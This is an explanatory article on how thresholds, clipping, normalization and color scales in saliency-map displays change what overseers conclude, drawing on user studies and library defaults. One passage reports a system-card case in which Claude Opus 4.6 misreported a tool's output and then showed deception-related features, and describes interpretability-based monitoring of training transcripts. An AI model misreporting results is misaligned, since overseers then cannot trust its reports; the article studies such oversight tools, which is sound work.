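# How thresholds, bins and color scales in interpretability displays affect what overseers conclude

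## From a model's scores to a picture

An interpretability method is a procedure for explaining part of what an AI model does, usually by assigning numbers to the model's input or internal components. People seldom read those numbers directly. Software turns them into a colored image, highlighted text or a diagram, which an overseer, such as a developer, auditor or clinician, uses to judge the model. Every display depends on choices the method leaves open, such as which numbers to omit, how to group the rest and which color represents a high value. These choices can change what an overseer concludes even when the model and the numbers stay the same.

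### What the methods produce and who reads it

Interpretability methods most commonly produce a list of attribution scores, each giving the contribution of one part of the input, or of one internal component, to the model's output. For images, Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* describes a method that returns one score per pixel for a given class. The score is positive if the pixel counted for that class and negative if it counted against it. The scores, arranged by pixel position, form a saliency map.

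What a score means depends on the method. Gradient-only methods estimate how the class score would change if part of the image changed slightly. Grad-CAM, which appears most often below, does this for coarse regions rather than single pixels. Path methods such as Integrated Gradients compare the image with a neutral reference, for example an all-black picture, and divide the difference between the two predictions among the pixels. Their scores therefore add up to that difference, whereas Grad-CAM's scores have no such defined total.

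Researchers who study language models often work with features, which are directions or units inside the model that respond to some pattern in the input. They can also draw an attribution graph, a diagram of the features active on one prompt and their estimated influence on each other and on the output.

In February 2026, Anthropic used both feature activations and an attribution graph to judge Claude Opus 4.6, and described the case in the system card, the test report a developer publishes with a model. Auditors had given the model a math problem whose answer is 491 and a software tool that wrongly returned 492. The model reported that the tool had returned 491. Investigators found that some of the features active on the transcript were related to bugs and deception, and began to ask whether the model was intentionally misreporting the result to deceive. They then computed an attribution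 graph, which pointed to a more benign cause. The model had already computed 491 while processing the problem, before it called the tool. When it produced its answer, one mechanism drew on the tool's output and promoted 492, but another drew on the earlier computation and had the stronger effect, so the model reported 491.

However, features for deception became active just after the false report. A tool that translates a model's internal activations into words gave similar descriptions. Anthropic concluded that the earlier computation had caused the false report, and that the model afterwards represented its own behavior as misleading. An overseer with only the feature display might have suspected a plan to deceive, while one with only the graph might have missed the deception features. The case shows how much a judgment about intent can depend on which display the overseer has. It cannot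 isolate the effect of how either display was drawn, because the two came from different computations. Outside readers have less evidence, since the published graph is a schematic with two competing paths.

Much selection can happen before a person looks at anything. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, Anthropic flagged only those training transcripts on which a feature's peak activation reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. A Claude-based pipeline grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded the uninteresting groups, and staff reviewed the most concerning ones by hand. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a setup without heatmaps, in which a Claude-based investigator reads plain-language descriptions of activations and people review the groups of findings. Research on human color perception has little bearing on the investigator's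 step.

Clinicians mostly see simpler pictures. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) asked 94 student and qualified radiographers to look for pathology in X-rays of the arm and hand. Participants then saw the same X-ray overlaid with a heatmap, which shows each score as a color, and could change their minds. Later they also saw the AI's diagnosis with a percentage confidence. The AI was right on 12 of the 21 examinations. Its feedback improved accuracy except on examinations the AI got wrong and, for students, on examinations that showed pathology.

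### The steps from score to color

Seven decisions lie between the list of scores and the finished picture.

The display can give negative scores their own color, drop them, or ignore the sign and color every pixel by magnitude. Grad-CAM drops them, on the argument that only evidence for the chosen class matters. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, warn against ignoring the sign, because the maps of two very different networks can then look alike. They color positive scores green and negative ones red. They also found that negative scores often just run alongside positive ones at object edges and add clutter. They advise showing experts both signs at first, then hiding the negative scores if they prove mostly redundant.

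Normalization rescales the scores to a fixed range, typically 0 to 1, or 0 to 255 for screen brightness. If the software does this separately for each image, the highest score in every image becomes 1, however small it was, so a color shows only how a score compares with that image's maximum. *An interpretable ultrasound-based deep learning system for early breast cancer* (2026) normalized its Grad-CAM heatmaps to the range 0 to 1 and "qualitatively" defined the regions with higher values as hotspots.

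Clipping shows every score beyond a limit as if it equaled that limit. Designers may set the limit as a value or a percentile. Clipping at the top leaves more of the color range for the lower scores but makes the highest ones indistinguishable.

A threshold is a cutoff score below which the display shows nothing. It can also be a limit on how many items are shown. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (2025) showed six ophthalmologists up to 12 boxes around the regions of a retinal photograph with the highest evidence, so a region that ranked thirteenth got no box, whatever its score.

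Binning groups continuous scores into a few classes, each with one color or label. Contour lines have a similar effect. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) uses contour lines at five equally spaced levels, so a reader can tell which two levels a point lies between but not its exact score.

The next step is to choose a color scale, the ordered set of colors that represents low to high scores. Color scales follow no shared convention. Zhao and colleagues' heatmaps showed the most important regions in bright yellow, Sundararajan and colleagues' in green, and Rainey and colleagues' in white.

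The last step lays the colors over the original image. A Grad-CAM map is coarser than the photograph, so software enlarges it to fit, and any fine outline around a colored area comes from the enlargement, not the model. The overlay can also hide the part of the image it is meant to highlight. Sundararajan and colleagues put their colors on a grayscale copy so that they would not clash with the colors of the image. For readers who need to see the image underneath, they suggested outlines or a click to switch between picture and overlay.

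One formula covers several of these steps. Zhao and colleagues use a transfer function, the rule that turns a score into a color, with a lower limit p0 and an upper limit p1. For a score t, already normalized to the range 0 to 1, it gives a position f(t) on the color scale:

- f(t) = 0 if t ≤ p0
- f(t) = (t − p0) / (p1 − p0) if p0 < t ≤ p1
- f(t) = 1 if t > p1

With p0 = 0.2 and p1 = 0.8, a score of 0.1 maps to 0 and gets the lowest color. A score of 0.35 maps to 0.25, a quarter of the way up the color scale. Scores of 0.85 and 1 both map to 1 and look identical. The score midway between p0 and p1 gets the middle color, and the distance between p0 and p1 is the width of the range within which the display can show differences.

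As the two limits move together, the range between them narrows, and at p0 = p1 it disappears. The middle line of the formula then applies to no score. Scores at or below the limit map to 0 and scores above it map to 1, which gives a binary mask, a display with two states. A mask and a heatmap of the same scores differ only in the values of p0 and p1. Binning also requires a number of classes, because the sloping part of the formula has no steps.

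### Three sources of error

An overseer may find an explanation odd for three quite different reasons, which Sundararajan and colleagues set apart.

A strange-looking map can be accurate and valuable, because the model may rely on different evidence than the reader would. One retinal map, for example, highlighted a notch in the photograph that is not a sign of eye disease. The researchers suspected that certain makes of camera had supplied a disproportionate share of some kinds of cases, and that the model had learned to use the notch as a clue.

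The attribution method may misrepresent the model. *Saliency Maps* describes an experiment by Kindermans and colleagues, who added the same constant shift to every input image and adjusted a copy of a network to compensate. Both networks had the same predictions and gradients, but the explanations of them differed.

The display may also misrepresent the method's numbers. This is the error at issue here, and it can look like the other two or hide them. Suppose a region of an X-ray stays dark. The model may not have used the region, the method may have failed to register that the model used it, or a cutoff may have hidden an accurate score. The picture is the same in all three cases, but the last needs only a change of setting. A reader who blames the model for a display error may reject a sound model.

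Experiments can separate display error from other errors by holding the model and its scores fixed and varying only the picture, so that any change in readers' judgments comes from the display. Sundararajan and colleagues did this with ophthalmologists, and Zhao and colleagues with college students and online participants. The line between method and display is not always sharp. For example, Grad-CAM's removal of negative scores could be classed as either, because it is part of the published formula.

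Sundararajan and colleagues point out that readers may start to ignore a cluttered picture, but that a picture tuned to highlight only what experts already consider important will confirm their expectations. A picture tuned that way would have left out the notch, so the display readers find easiest is not necessarily the best.

### What a reader sees and what the numbers hold

According to Zhao and colleagues, a reader picks out the important parts of the photograph and the highlighted parts of the map, compares the two, and then decides what the model will predict. If the highlighted area matches a beagle well, the reader will expect the prediction "beagle", even when the model predicts "grass". So the reader's conclusion depends on how much of the map they can see and how compact it looks.

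Coverage is the share of the total attribution that a reader can see in the display. It equals the sum of the visible scores' magnitudes divided by the sum of all the scores' magnitudes. Sundararajan and colleagues introduced the term as a requirement that a large fraction of the important features be visible. For Integrated Gradients with only positive scores, coverage of 0.6 means that the visible pixels account for 60 percent of the difference between the predictions for the image and the reference. One can compute the same ratio for Grad-CAM, but its total has a less definite meaning.

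Apparent localization is how much an explanation looks concentrated in a few places to a reader. Researchers can also calculate how concentrated the scores themselves are. Zhao and colleagues used entropy, a measure of how varied the values in a map are, and found that low-entropy maps show tightly concentrated regions. Apparent localization can differ from the calculated concentration because a high threshold makes diffuse scores look compact.

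Apparent certainty is how settled and reliable an explanation looks. Attribution scores do not measure whether it is either. A high score means that a region contributed a lot to the prediction, but the model may still be unsure of that prediction, and the score may change on a second run. Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, showed 47 neurosurgeons a still frame from pituitary surgery with several mock-up overlays. The surgeons rated how well each overlay showed them the accuracy of the AI's prediction. A certainty map averaged 4.32 and a saliency map 3.53. The saliency map ranked last of the five techniques, and one surgeon remarked that it did not indicate the model's confidence, but 3.53 is still a high rating for an image that contains no information about accuracy. Dark blue meant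 strong certainty in one overlay and high importance in the other, and the surgeons could tell which only from the accompanying text. The study is only indirect evidence about apparent certainty, because the surgeons were asked about the AI's prediction rather than the explanation.

The standard for judging a display against its numbers predates all of these methods. Mackinlay (1986), in *Automating the Design of Graphical Presentations of Relational Information*, was designing a program to draw charts automatically and needed a test for whether a chart suits its data. His expressiveness principle, as the University of Washington's *CSE512 Design* slides give it, is that a graphic should express all the facts in the data and only those facts. For attribution scores, the relevant facts are the relationships between scores, namely which is larger, by how much, and which are equal. A display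 breaks the principle if it hides a real difference or shows a boundary that isn't in the data. Hardly any picture of a million pixels can preserve every relationship, so it matters which ones a display loses and whether the reader knows.

A small invented example makes that easier to check. A method divides a photograph into twelve patches and gives them these scores:

40, 12, 9, 8, 6, 6, 5, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1

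All the scores are positive and they sum to 100, so each score is also that patch's percentage of the total. The top patch's score is more than three times the next highest, which is 12. From there down, consecutive scores differ by at most 3, two patches tie at 6 and two at 4, and nothing in the list separates an important group from an unimportant one. The eleven patches below the top one together hold 60 percent of the attribution.

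## Scaling and clipping the scores

The simplest way to color the twelve patches is to divide every score by the highest one. The top patch, with a score of 40, gets position 1 on the color scale, and the next, with 12, gets position 0.3. The other ten all fall in the lowest quarter of the scale. If the scale runs from black to bright green, a reader would see one bright patch and eleven dim ones, and could easily conclude that the model had relied on the bright patch alone, even though it holds only 40 percent of the attribution.

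The colors in this picture are accurate in the sense that they are proportional to the scores. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property graphical integrity, meaning that a feature with twice the attribution of another should look twice as bright. They add that a display can hardly achieve this exactly, because people do not perceive brightness linearly. Even a proportional picture can leave most of the attribution too dark to see.

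### Long-tailed scores

The scores in saliency maps of real photographs are often more uneven than those of the twelve patches. They are long-tailed, meaning that a few pixels score very high while a great many score low but together hold most of the attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues showed this with a photograph of a fireboat spraying water. Using GoogleNet, a network that recognizes objects, they computed Integrated Gradients scores for the label "fireboat", with a black image as the reference. They kept the positive scores and scaled them so that the highest got a brightness of 255, the maximum on a standard screen.

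The resulting map highlighted the water jets on the left, but the jets on the right and the structure of the boat stayed dark. The map looked much like a second one that showed only the 500 highest-scoring pixels, which held just 7.7 percent of the attribution.

Other images showed the same pattern. Across 63 images and three attribution methods, the researchers found that around 150,000 of roughly a million pixels, or 15 percent, held 80 percent of the attribution. The scores are therefore somewhat concentrated, but the unclipped maps greatly exaggerate this. They show only about 500 pixels, roughly 1/300 of the number that hold 80 percent of the attribution.

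If we rank the fireboat's pixels from the highest score down and stop once they hold 75 percent of the attribution, the last pixel has about one twenty-fifth of the top score. With the top pixel at a brightness of 255, the last one is at about 10, which a reader cannot tell from black.

In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) noticed that a few pixels have much higher gradients than the average and can "throw off color scales completely". Without a cap, some of their maps would have come out almost entirely black. They capped the scores at the 99th percentile, the value that 99 percent of the pixels do not exceed, and found that this was enough to make the maps coherent.

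### What clipping gains and loses

Sundararajan and colleagues applied the same cap to the fireboat. The ratio between the highest displayed score and the last one needed for 75 percent coverage fell from 25 to 5, which gave that last pixel a brightness of about 50, visible against black. The cap also makes the top 1 percent of pixels, about 10,000 in an image of a million, look the same. The researchers considered this worthwhile because brightness stops being proportional to score for only a small fraction of the pixels, while three quarters of the attribution becomes visible.

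The twelve patches show both effects. Without clipping, only the top patch reaches the middle of the color scale, and it holds 40 percent of the attribution. With the scores clipped at 12, six patches reach the middle and together hold 81 percent, so the explanation looks spread out. But the patches that score 40 and 12 now have the same color, which hides the largest difference in the list, and a reader would see them as equally important.

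The count is also sensitive to the exact limit. Two of the six patches have a score of 6, which is exactly the middle when the limit is 12. A limit of 13 is no harder to justify from the scores, but it puts those two patches below the middle and leaves four patches with 69 percent.

The better limit depends on the overseer's question. The unclipped picture is more useful for checking whether one region outweighs all the others, and the clipped one for finding out what else the model used. Showing only one picture will probably mislead an overseer who has the other question in mind.

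A percentile cap also needs many scores to be effective. Capping at the 99th percentile can lower the top 10,000 scores in a map of a million pixels, but only the top one in a map of twelve patches, where the cap lies between the two highest scores. A cap that works well for pixel-level methods may therefore do very little for a coarse method such as Grad-CAM if the software applies it before enlarging the map.

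### Which maps ophthalmologists preferred

Sundararajan and colleagues also tested whether experts like the trade-off. Five board-certified ophthalmologists assessed photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes. Each image went to two of them, who judged it independently. They first graded the plain photograph on the standard five-step scale or marked it as ungradable. Then they saw two maps of the same attribution scores side by side, in random left-right order, and chose the one that better supported their evaluation. They could also give reasons, for example that a map missed important features or highlighted irrelevant ones, and could say that they had changed their diagnosis.

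The first comparison used 87 images and tested an unclipped map against one that clipped scores at the 95th percentile and set those below the 30th percentile to zero. The clipped map cut off considerably more of the high scores than the fireboat map did. The doctors preferred the unclipped map about two to one.

Their reasons were less one-sided, since the unclipped maps missed important features more often, while the clipped maps more often highlighted irrelevant ones. When doctors did choose the clipped map, it was usually because the unclipped one had missed something. For example, in one eye with severe retinopathy, the unclipped map left out many of the small hemorrhages and bulging vessels in the lower right and only faintly marked a vessel abnormality that matters for the diagnosis. Both doctors who judged that image preferred the clipped version.

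The second comparison used 51 images and set the clipped map against outlines. To make the outlines, the researchers filled small holes in the colored areas, removed stray specks, and drew borders around the regions with the most attribution. The doctors again preferred the outlines by about two to one, even though the outlines missed features more often than the clipped map. In 31 of the 36 judgments against the outlines, the doctor cited a missed feature. The researchers didn't compare outlines directly with unclipped maps because the doctors' time was limited.

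The researchers concluded that their clipping had been too aggressive. Once a map covered the essential features, showing more of the attribution mostly added regions that doctors thought irrelevant. They suggested tuning the limit or giving readers a slider to set it themselves. A slider would show readers how much the map depends on the limit, but it would also let them keep adjusting until the map matches what they already believe.

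This is decent evidence that clipping changes how experts judge a map when the scores stay the same, but much weaker evidence about which map is better. The analysis treated every judgment as independent, although they all came from the same five people. More importantly, the doctors had already graded the photograph when they chose the map that better supported their evaluation, so the question favored maps that matched their own reading. A region they called irrelevant may be one the model used, like the camera notch that appeared in one of the clipped maps. The researchers acknowledge this and say they used preference because they had no independent standard for a correct visualization.

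*Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (Sayres, Taly and colleagues, 2019), a related study by several of the same researchers, did measure accuracy. Ten ophthalmologists graded 1,796 retinal photographs unaided, with the model's predicted grades, or with the grades plus a heatmap. Grades plus heatmaps improved accuracy for patients with retinopathy but reduced it for patients without it. In most cases, the heatmap gave no benefit beyond the grades alone.

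An earlier abstract of the study, by Taly, Joseph and colleagues (2019), has slightly different counts of doctors and images. For eyes with disease, it reports that doctors chose the right grade 47.5 percent of the time unaided, 56.9 percent with the model's grades, and 61.5 percent with the heatmap as well. Neither version of the study compared clipped maps with unclipped ones, so doctors' preferences in the side-by-side test don't show how many diagnoses clipping would gain or lose.

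### What attribution software does by default

A developer who leaves these settings alone gets whatever the software's makers chose, and the makers chose quite differently.

Captum, an open-source library from Meta, clips by share of attribution instead of share of pixels. As of June 2026, its image function takes the absolute value of every pixel's score, sorts the results from lowest to highest, and adds them up until the total reaches 98 percent of the attribution. The score at that point becomes the upper limit. The `outlier_perc` setting controls the percentage of attribution left above that limit, and its default is 2.

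Clipping the top 2 percent of total attribution affects far fewer pixels than capping scores at the 98th or 99th percentile. In the fireboat image, the top 500 pixels held 7.7 percent of the attribution, so the top 2 percent must lie in about 130 pixels or fewer. A cap at the 99th percentile would affect thousands of pixels.

The default setting clips none of the twelve patch scores. The eleven lower scores add up to 60, so the running total passes 98 only when it includes the top patch, which sets the limit at that patch's score of 40. A user would have to raise the setting from 2 to 40 to clip the scores at 12. The default clips nothing whenever the top score is more than 2 percent of the total. This will often be true of coarse maps with few regions, where a dominant score will leave the others dim.

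In Captum's tutorial *Model Interpretation for Pretrained Deep Learning Models*, the first heatmap explains why a network labeled a photograph "goose", and it departs from the library's default settings. It shows only positive scores, sets `outlier_perc` to 1, and uses a custom color scale that goes from white to black over the first quarter of the range and then stays black. This color scale clips the scores regardless of what the scaling step did, because every score above a quarter of the limit looks the same. With these settings, seven of the twelve patches, which hold 86 percent of the attribution, would be at least medium gray. With the same function and scores but the default settings, only one patch reaches the middle of the scale.

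Zennit, another open-source library, does not clip scores by default. It maps the lowest score in the image to the bottom of the color scale and the highest to the top. Its default colors run from blue through white to red, and many readers will take blue to mean evidence against the prediction. But white marks the midpoint between the lowest and highest scores, which is usually not zero. Zennit's *Visualizing Results* gives an example with values from −0.5 to 1, where white falls at 0.25, so zero and small positive scores appear blue. The guide warns that this makes the attribution look predominantly negative and recommends a symmetric setting that puts white at zero, but Zennit's reference documentation lists that setting as off by default.

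The twelve patches' scores run from 1 to 40, so this default puts white at 20.5. Every score is positive, but only the top patch is red. The other eleven are blue, so sixty percent of the attribution would look like evidence against the prediction.

Stretching the color scale from the lowest score to the highest also exaggerates small differences. If all twelve patches had scores between 8 and 9, the model would have relied on them almost equally, but the picture would still run from full blue to full red. Starting the scale at zero would avoid this, since every patch would then fall in the top ninth of the scale.

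By default, Google's cloud service Vertex AI clips scores below the 62nd percentile and above the 99.9th, according to Google Cloud's programming reference, *Class ExplanationMetadata.InputMetadata.Visualization (1.48.0)*. It also shows only positive scores and, for Integrated Gradients, draws outlines instead of pixels. The sample settings in Google Cloud's *Configure feature-based visualization settings* raise the lower bound to the 70th percentile for Integrated Gradients. For XRAI, which scores regions, the guide recommends starting with no clipping.

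The documentation is unclear about what happens to attributions above the percentile. The setting has "clip" in its name, which usually means lowering values above a limit to that limit, but the description says that it excludes these attributions from the highlighted areas. Taken literally, this means the strongest pixels would not be highlighted.

The guide also labels its sample pictures "Highly predictive only", "Moderately predictive" and "Almost all" according to their clipping levels. A percentile cannot support such labels, because a lower bound at the 70th percentile keeps about 30 percent of the scores in any image, whether they account for a large change in the prediction or a tiny one. Google Cloud stopped adding features to Vertex Explainable AI, which produces these maps, on March 16, 2026, and will shut it down a year later, but maps made with these settings will remain in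 reports and slides.

| Software | Scores shown | Bottom of the scale | Top of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captum, default | Absolute values | Zero | Score at which the running total reaches 98 percent of the attribution |
| Captum, first tutorial heatmap | Positive only | Zero | A quarter of the score at which the running total reaches 99 percent |
| Zennit, default | Both signs | Lowest score in the image | Highest score in the image |
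| Google Cloud, Vertex AI default | Positive only | 62nd percentile | 99.9th percentile |

### One scale for each image

These defaults all set their limits from each image's own values, which hides how strong an explanation is compared with others.

Suppose a second photograph's patches have exactly one hundredth of the earlier scores: 0.40, 0.12, 0.09 and so on. With Integrated Gradients, these scores would account for a change in the prediction one hundredth as large. If each heatmap were scaled to its own maximum, the two would be identical. With a shared limit of 40, the second photograph's highest score would be at 0.01 on the color scale, and its heatmap would look blank.

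Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, encountered this problem with a network that looks for disease and damage in barley grains. They propose one limit for the whole set of images, at the 99th percentile of the scores, because a single outlier could darken every map if the limit were the highest score. They did not test whether this helped readers judge the grains.

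A shared limit seems the better default for anyone comparing images, but it makes sense only within one attribution method, because different methods produce scores of very different sizes. It also needs a reference set, which a clinician with a single X-ray won't have unless the software supplies one. Even with a shared limit, a faint map does not always mean that the model relies weakly on the features shown. Smilkov and colleagues explain that an important feature can saturate the class score, so that the feature matters a great deal overall while a small change to it has almost no effect. A map of raw gradients would show that feature as weak on any scale.

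*Expresso-AI* (2026), which explains a model that looks for signs of depression in videos of people, uses one limit for all the frames in a clip. Its rule scales 98 percent of the attribution into the range from 0 to 1 and treats the other 2 percent as outliers. A viewer can therefore compare one moment of a clip with another. If the software scaled every frame separately, a frame that hardly affected the prediction would have highlights as strong as those in the decisive one. The same problem remains between clips, because each clip has its own limit.

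Captum has a partial safeguard against very weak maps. If the upper limit is below 0.00001, it issues a warning that the picture may be misleading but still scales the scores. It returns a blank map only if the limit is exactly zero. The warning goes to the person running the code, so an overseer who later gets the saved image won't see it.

The cutoff is also a poor test of weakness. If a prediction changed by 1.0 and a million pixels shared that change equally, each would score 0.000001 and trigger the warning, even though the explanation accounts for the whole prediction. The second set of patches above, with a top score of 0.40, would not trigger it.

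A color bar does not help much either. Captum leaves it off by default. If a user turns it on, it shows the rescaled values, so it runs from 0 to 1 whether the explanation is strong or weak.

Scaling of this kind might contribute to errors on healthy patients. A map of a healthy retina would still have a brightest spot, which a doctor could mistake for a sign of disease. This would fit the lower accuracy that Sayres and colleagues found for patients without retinopathy, but it is only a guess, because doctors in that experimental condition also saw the model's grades and the study did not vary the scaling.

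### Positive, negative and absolute scores

How the sign is handled can change a map as much as the limits do. Suppose the patch that scored 12 had instead scored −12, meaning that it counted against the prediction. A map of absolute values would look the same as before, with this patch as the second strongest, and an overseer would take it for support. A map of only positive scores would show the patch as empty, as if it had no influence on the prediction.

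Whether discarding the sign of a score matters depends on what the sign means, which differs between methods. In Integrated Gradients, a negative score means that the pixel lowered the prediction relative to the reference image. In a raw gradient, it means that making the pixel brighter would lower the class score. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a ball, which has negative gradients when it is dark on a bright background and positive ones when it is white on a dark background, though both are evidence for "ball". They found that absolute values gave clearer pictures for ordinary photographs, while the positive gradients were the useful ones for handwritten digits, which are always white in their dataset. Absolute values are therefore a sensible choice for raw gradients of photographs, but a riskier one for methods whose sign separates evidence for a class from evidence against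 it.

A display loses little by leaving out negative scores that run alongside positive ones, as they did throughout the fireboat image. Occasionally, though, Sundararajan and colleagues saw an entire feature with negative scores, meaning that it counted against the prediction. An overseer would want to know about such a feature, but both the absolute-value default and the positive-only default hide that its scores are negative. The Google Cloud guide suggests switching to negative scores when debugging a model.

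Color images need an additional, less visible step, because many methods give each pixel separate scores for red, green and blue, which the software has to combine before it can draw a single map. Tětková and colleagues compared several ways of combining them and warn that some discard the sign. The order of operations also matters. If a pixel scores +5 for red, −5 for green and 0 for blue, Captum adds the scores and then takes the absolute value, which gives 0. An example in the Zennit guide takes the absolute values first and then adds them, which gives 10. The pixel is blank in one map and possibly among the brightest in the other, though both maps show "absolute" attribution.

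Some methods also multiply each score by the brightness of the pixel. Smilkov and colleagues found that this gives simpler and sharper maps, but that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph. A black-and-white edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the map even if the scores have none. If black has the value 0, a black ball on a white background will always be 0 in the map, however much the model relied on it.

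A reader cannot work out any of these choices from the colors alone. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend labeling every map with the class it explains, the model's prediction score, and whether the colors distinguish positive from negative. They also print the visualization settings next to one of their examples, an outlined photograph of an indigo bunting.

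## Cutoffs that hide low scores

A cutoff at the bottom of the scale removes low scores from the display, and many readers will then conclude that those parts of the input had no effect on the model's output. Clipping at the top makes strong scores look alike but leaves them all visible.

### Common rules

One common rule hides every score below half of the maximum. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), which proposes a new type of saliency map, uses this rule in its main results on how well maps overlap with objects and brain tumors. Zhao and colleagues instead used the midpoint between the lowest and highest scores as the cutoff. The two cutoffs are the same if the lowest score is zero, but otherwise they can differ a lot. For example, if twelve patches have scores ranging from 8 to 9, a cutoff at half the maximum is 4.5 and hides none of them, while a cutoff at the midpoint hides every patch below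 8.5.

Other researchers set the cutoff at the mean score plus one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. *Winsor-CAM* (2025) uses Otsu's method, which splits the scores at the point that makes the two groups most distinct. A percentile cutoff keeps a fixed share of the scores, and a top-k rule keeps a fixed number.

The twelve patches score 40, 12, 9, 8, 6, 6, 5, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The rules turn them into these pictures:

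| Rule | Cutoff | Patches shown | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the maximum | 20 | 1 | 40 percent |
| Midpoint of lowest and highest | 20.5 | 1 | 40 percent |
| Mean plus one standard deviation | 18.3 | 1 | 40 percent |
| Otsu's method | Between 12 and 40 | 1 | 40 percent |
| 75th percentile | 8.25 | 3 | 61 percent |
| Top five | None | 5 | 75 percent |

The first four rules agree here only because the top score is so far above the rest. If it were 15 instead of 40, a cutoff at half the maximum would show four patches, the midpoint would show three, and the mean plus one standard deviation would show two. Some or all of the patches that score 12, 9 and 8 would then appear, even though their scores hadn't changed. Under these rules, whether a reader sees a patch depends partly on the top score.

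Very different sets of scores can produce a picture with only one visible patch, which makes an explanation look as localized as possible. Under the half-maximum rule, the other eleven patches could all score 0, so that the visible patch holds all of the attribution, or they could all score 19, so that it holds only 16 percent. A reader would see the same picture in both cases.

Percentile and top-k rules have the opposite weakness. They show the same number of patches whatever the scores are, so a nearly uniform explanation with scores between 8 and 9 would still appear as three or five distinct spots. The top-five rule also shows only one of the two patches that score 6, and which one it shows depends on how the software orders equal scores. A cutoff on the score itself would at least treat both patches the same way.

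None of these rules is based on how much attribution it hides. A designer could instead show patches from the highest score down until they hold, say, 80 percent of the total attribution, which takes six patches here. The choice of 80 percent would still be arbitrary, but the reader would know how much of the attribution is shown.

A cutoff that works for one image may also fail on the next. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) explains a model that classifies objects in radar images. Its procedure removes values below 45 percent of each map's maximum and draws a box around the largest connected area that remains. The researchers tried three cutoffs on several images and found that the best one differed from image to image. They warn that a fixed cutoff may locate some objects poorly.

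### LIME's limit on the number of items

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, one of the best-known explanation methods and the source of a popular top-k display. Given a photograph, LIME first divides it into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. It makes many copies of the photograph with random superpixels grayed out and records the model's prediction for each. It then fits a simple linear model to these predictions, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. Each superpixel's coefficient in the linear model is its attribution score.

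LIME first selects a limited number of superpixels, K, and then computes weights for only those. A superpixel it leaves out has no weight, so an overseer who wants to know about it has to rerun LIME with a larger K. The other displays compute low scores but hide them, and an overseer can reveal them by changing a setting.

In their image example, Ribeiro and colleagues had LIME select 10 superpixels (K = 10), highlighted only those with positive weights, and grayed out the rest of the image. A gray superpixel may therefore be one that LIME didn't select, or one that it selected and found to count against the prediction.

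Ribeiro and colleagues limit the number of features in an explanation because, they argue, nobody can understand a prediction from hundreds or thousands of contributing features, even if every weight is available. This is a good reason to have a limit, but it doesn't determine the number. They suggest that the limit, K, could be as large as the user can handle, but they use a constant value and leave other values to future work. DIANNA, a library with its own interface to LIME, has separate settings for the number of features, for showing only positive ones and for hiding the rest, so two LIME pictures of the same prediction can differ in all three.

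The superpixels that pass the cutoff may not be comparable with each other either. The developers of VisuaLIME, a rewrite of LIME, found that the original sets the opacity of a colored superpixel by the photograph's own color values instead of by the superpixel's weight, which they call "somewhat misleading". A bright part of the photograph could therefore look like strong evidence.

### Masks, contours and heatmaps compared

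An experiment that Zhao and colleagues presented at the CHI conference in 2023 provides the most direct evidence on how cutoffs affect readers. They recruited 90 people, 41 college students and 49 from the online platform Prolific. Thirty saw only binary masks, 30 only contour lines and 30 only heatmaps.

Each participant completed 60 trials. Each trial showed a photograph with an object outlined, beside a grid of nine pictures made from a single Grad-CAM map that differed only in their display settings. For masks, the researchers divided the range from 0 to 1 into nine equal parts and drew one threshold from each. For contours, they varied the lowest line in the same way. For heatmaps, they varied both the lower limit p0 and the upper limit p1.

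Zhao and colleagues asked participants to select every picture that faithfully captured the object, or none if none did. They were to check whether the highlighted area covered most of the object, stayed mostly within it, and included its most characteristic parts. The researchers had first tried showing one picture at a time, but the answers varied widely and depended heavily on the order of the pictures.

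They also measured how well each map overlapped with the object, using intersection over union. This is the area the highlighted region and the object share, divided by the total area they cover together. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

As overlap rose, participants accepted more of the nine settings, and the increase was about twice as steep for contours and heatmaps as for masks. Each 0.1 increase in overlap went with about 0.85 more accepted settings for contours (slope 8.53), 0.8 for heatmaps (7.96) and 0.4 for masks (4.36). Contours and heatmaps did not differ significantly, though participants reported more mental effort with contours.

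Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to readers' ability to discount weak scores in a heatmap, where they can see that a region outside the object is faint. A mask either gives that region the same color as the strongest one or removes it. For a map of a polar bear, one participant accepted six heatmaps, while another accepted only three masks. The masks cut the bear in two at the waist, where the scores were lower, while the heatmaps showed the waist as darker. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not record why participants made their choices.

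Participants accepted an average of 3.59 of the nine settings when the map spilled over the object and 2.41 when it fell short. This preference for spillover was strongest with contours and heatmaps. With masks and contours, participants preferred low cutoffs, which enlarge the highlighted area, for maps that fell short, and higher cutoffs, which shrink it, for maps that spilled over.

That last result is the most worrying for oversight. All nine pictures were made from the same scores, yet people accepted some and rejected others, favoring the cutoffs that made the highlighted area fit the object. Someone preparing a map for a report can choose such a cutoff without changing the model or the method, and the picture will look as if the model relied on little besides the object.

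In the heatmaps, p0 influenced acceptance the most. Since p0 acts as the cutoff, this suggests that designers should worry more about which low scores disappear than about where the top of the scale saturates. However, Zhao and colleagues found that people responded similarly to settings centered on 0.5, whether the range was narrow or ran from 0 to 1. This is hard to reconcile with the first finding, because p0 falls from 0.5 to 0 as the range widens. Both findings are rough, because the analysis divided all the combinations of p0 and p1 into only nine groups.

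Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous maps because they expected the display to matter little for a map that clearly fits or clearly misses. Their definitions cap the overlap at 0.25 for maps that spill over or fall short, and at a little under 0.5 for partial matches. The slopes therefore describe only poor and middling maps and can't be extended to good ones.

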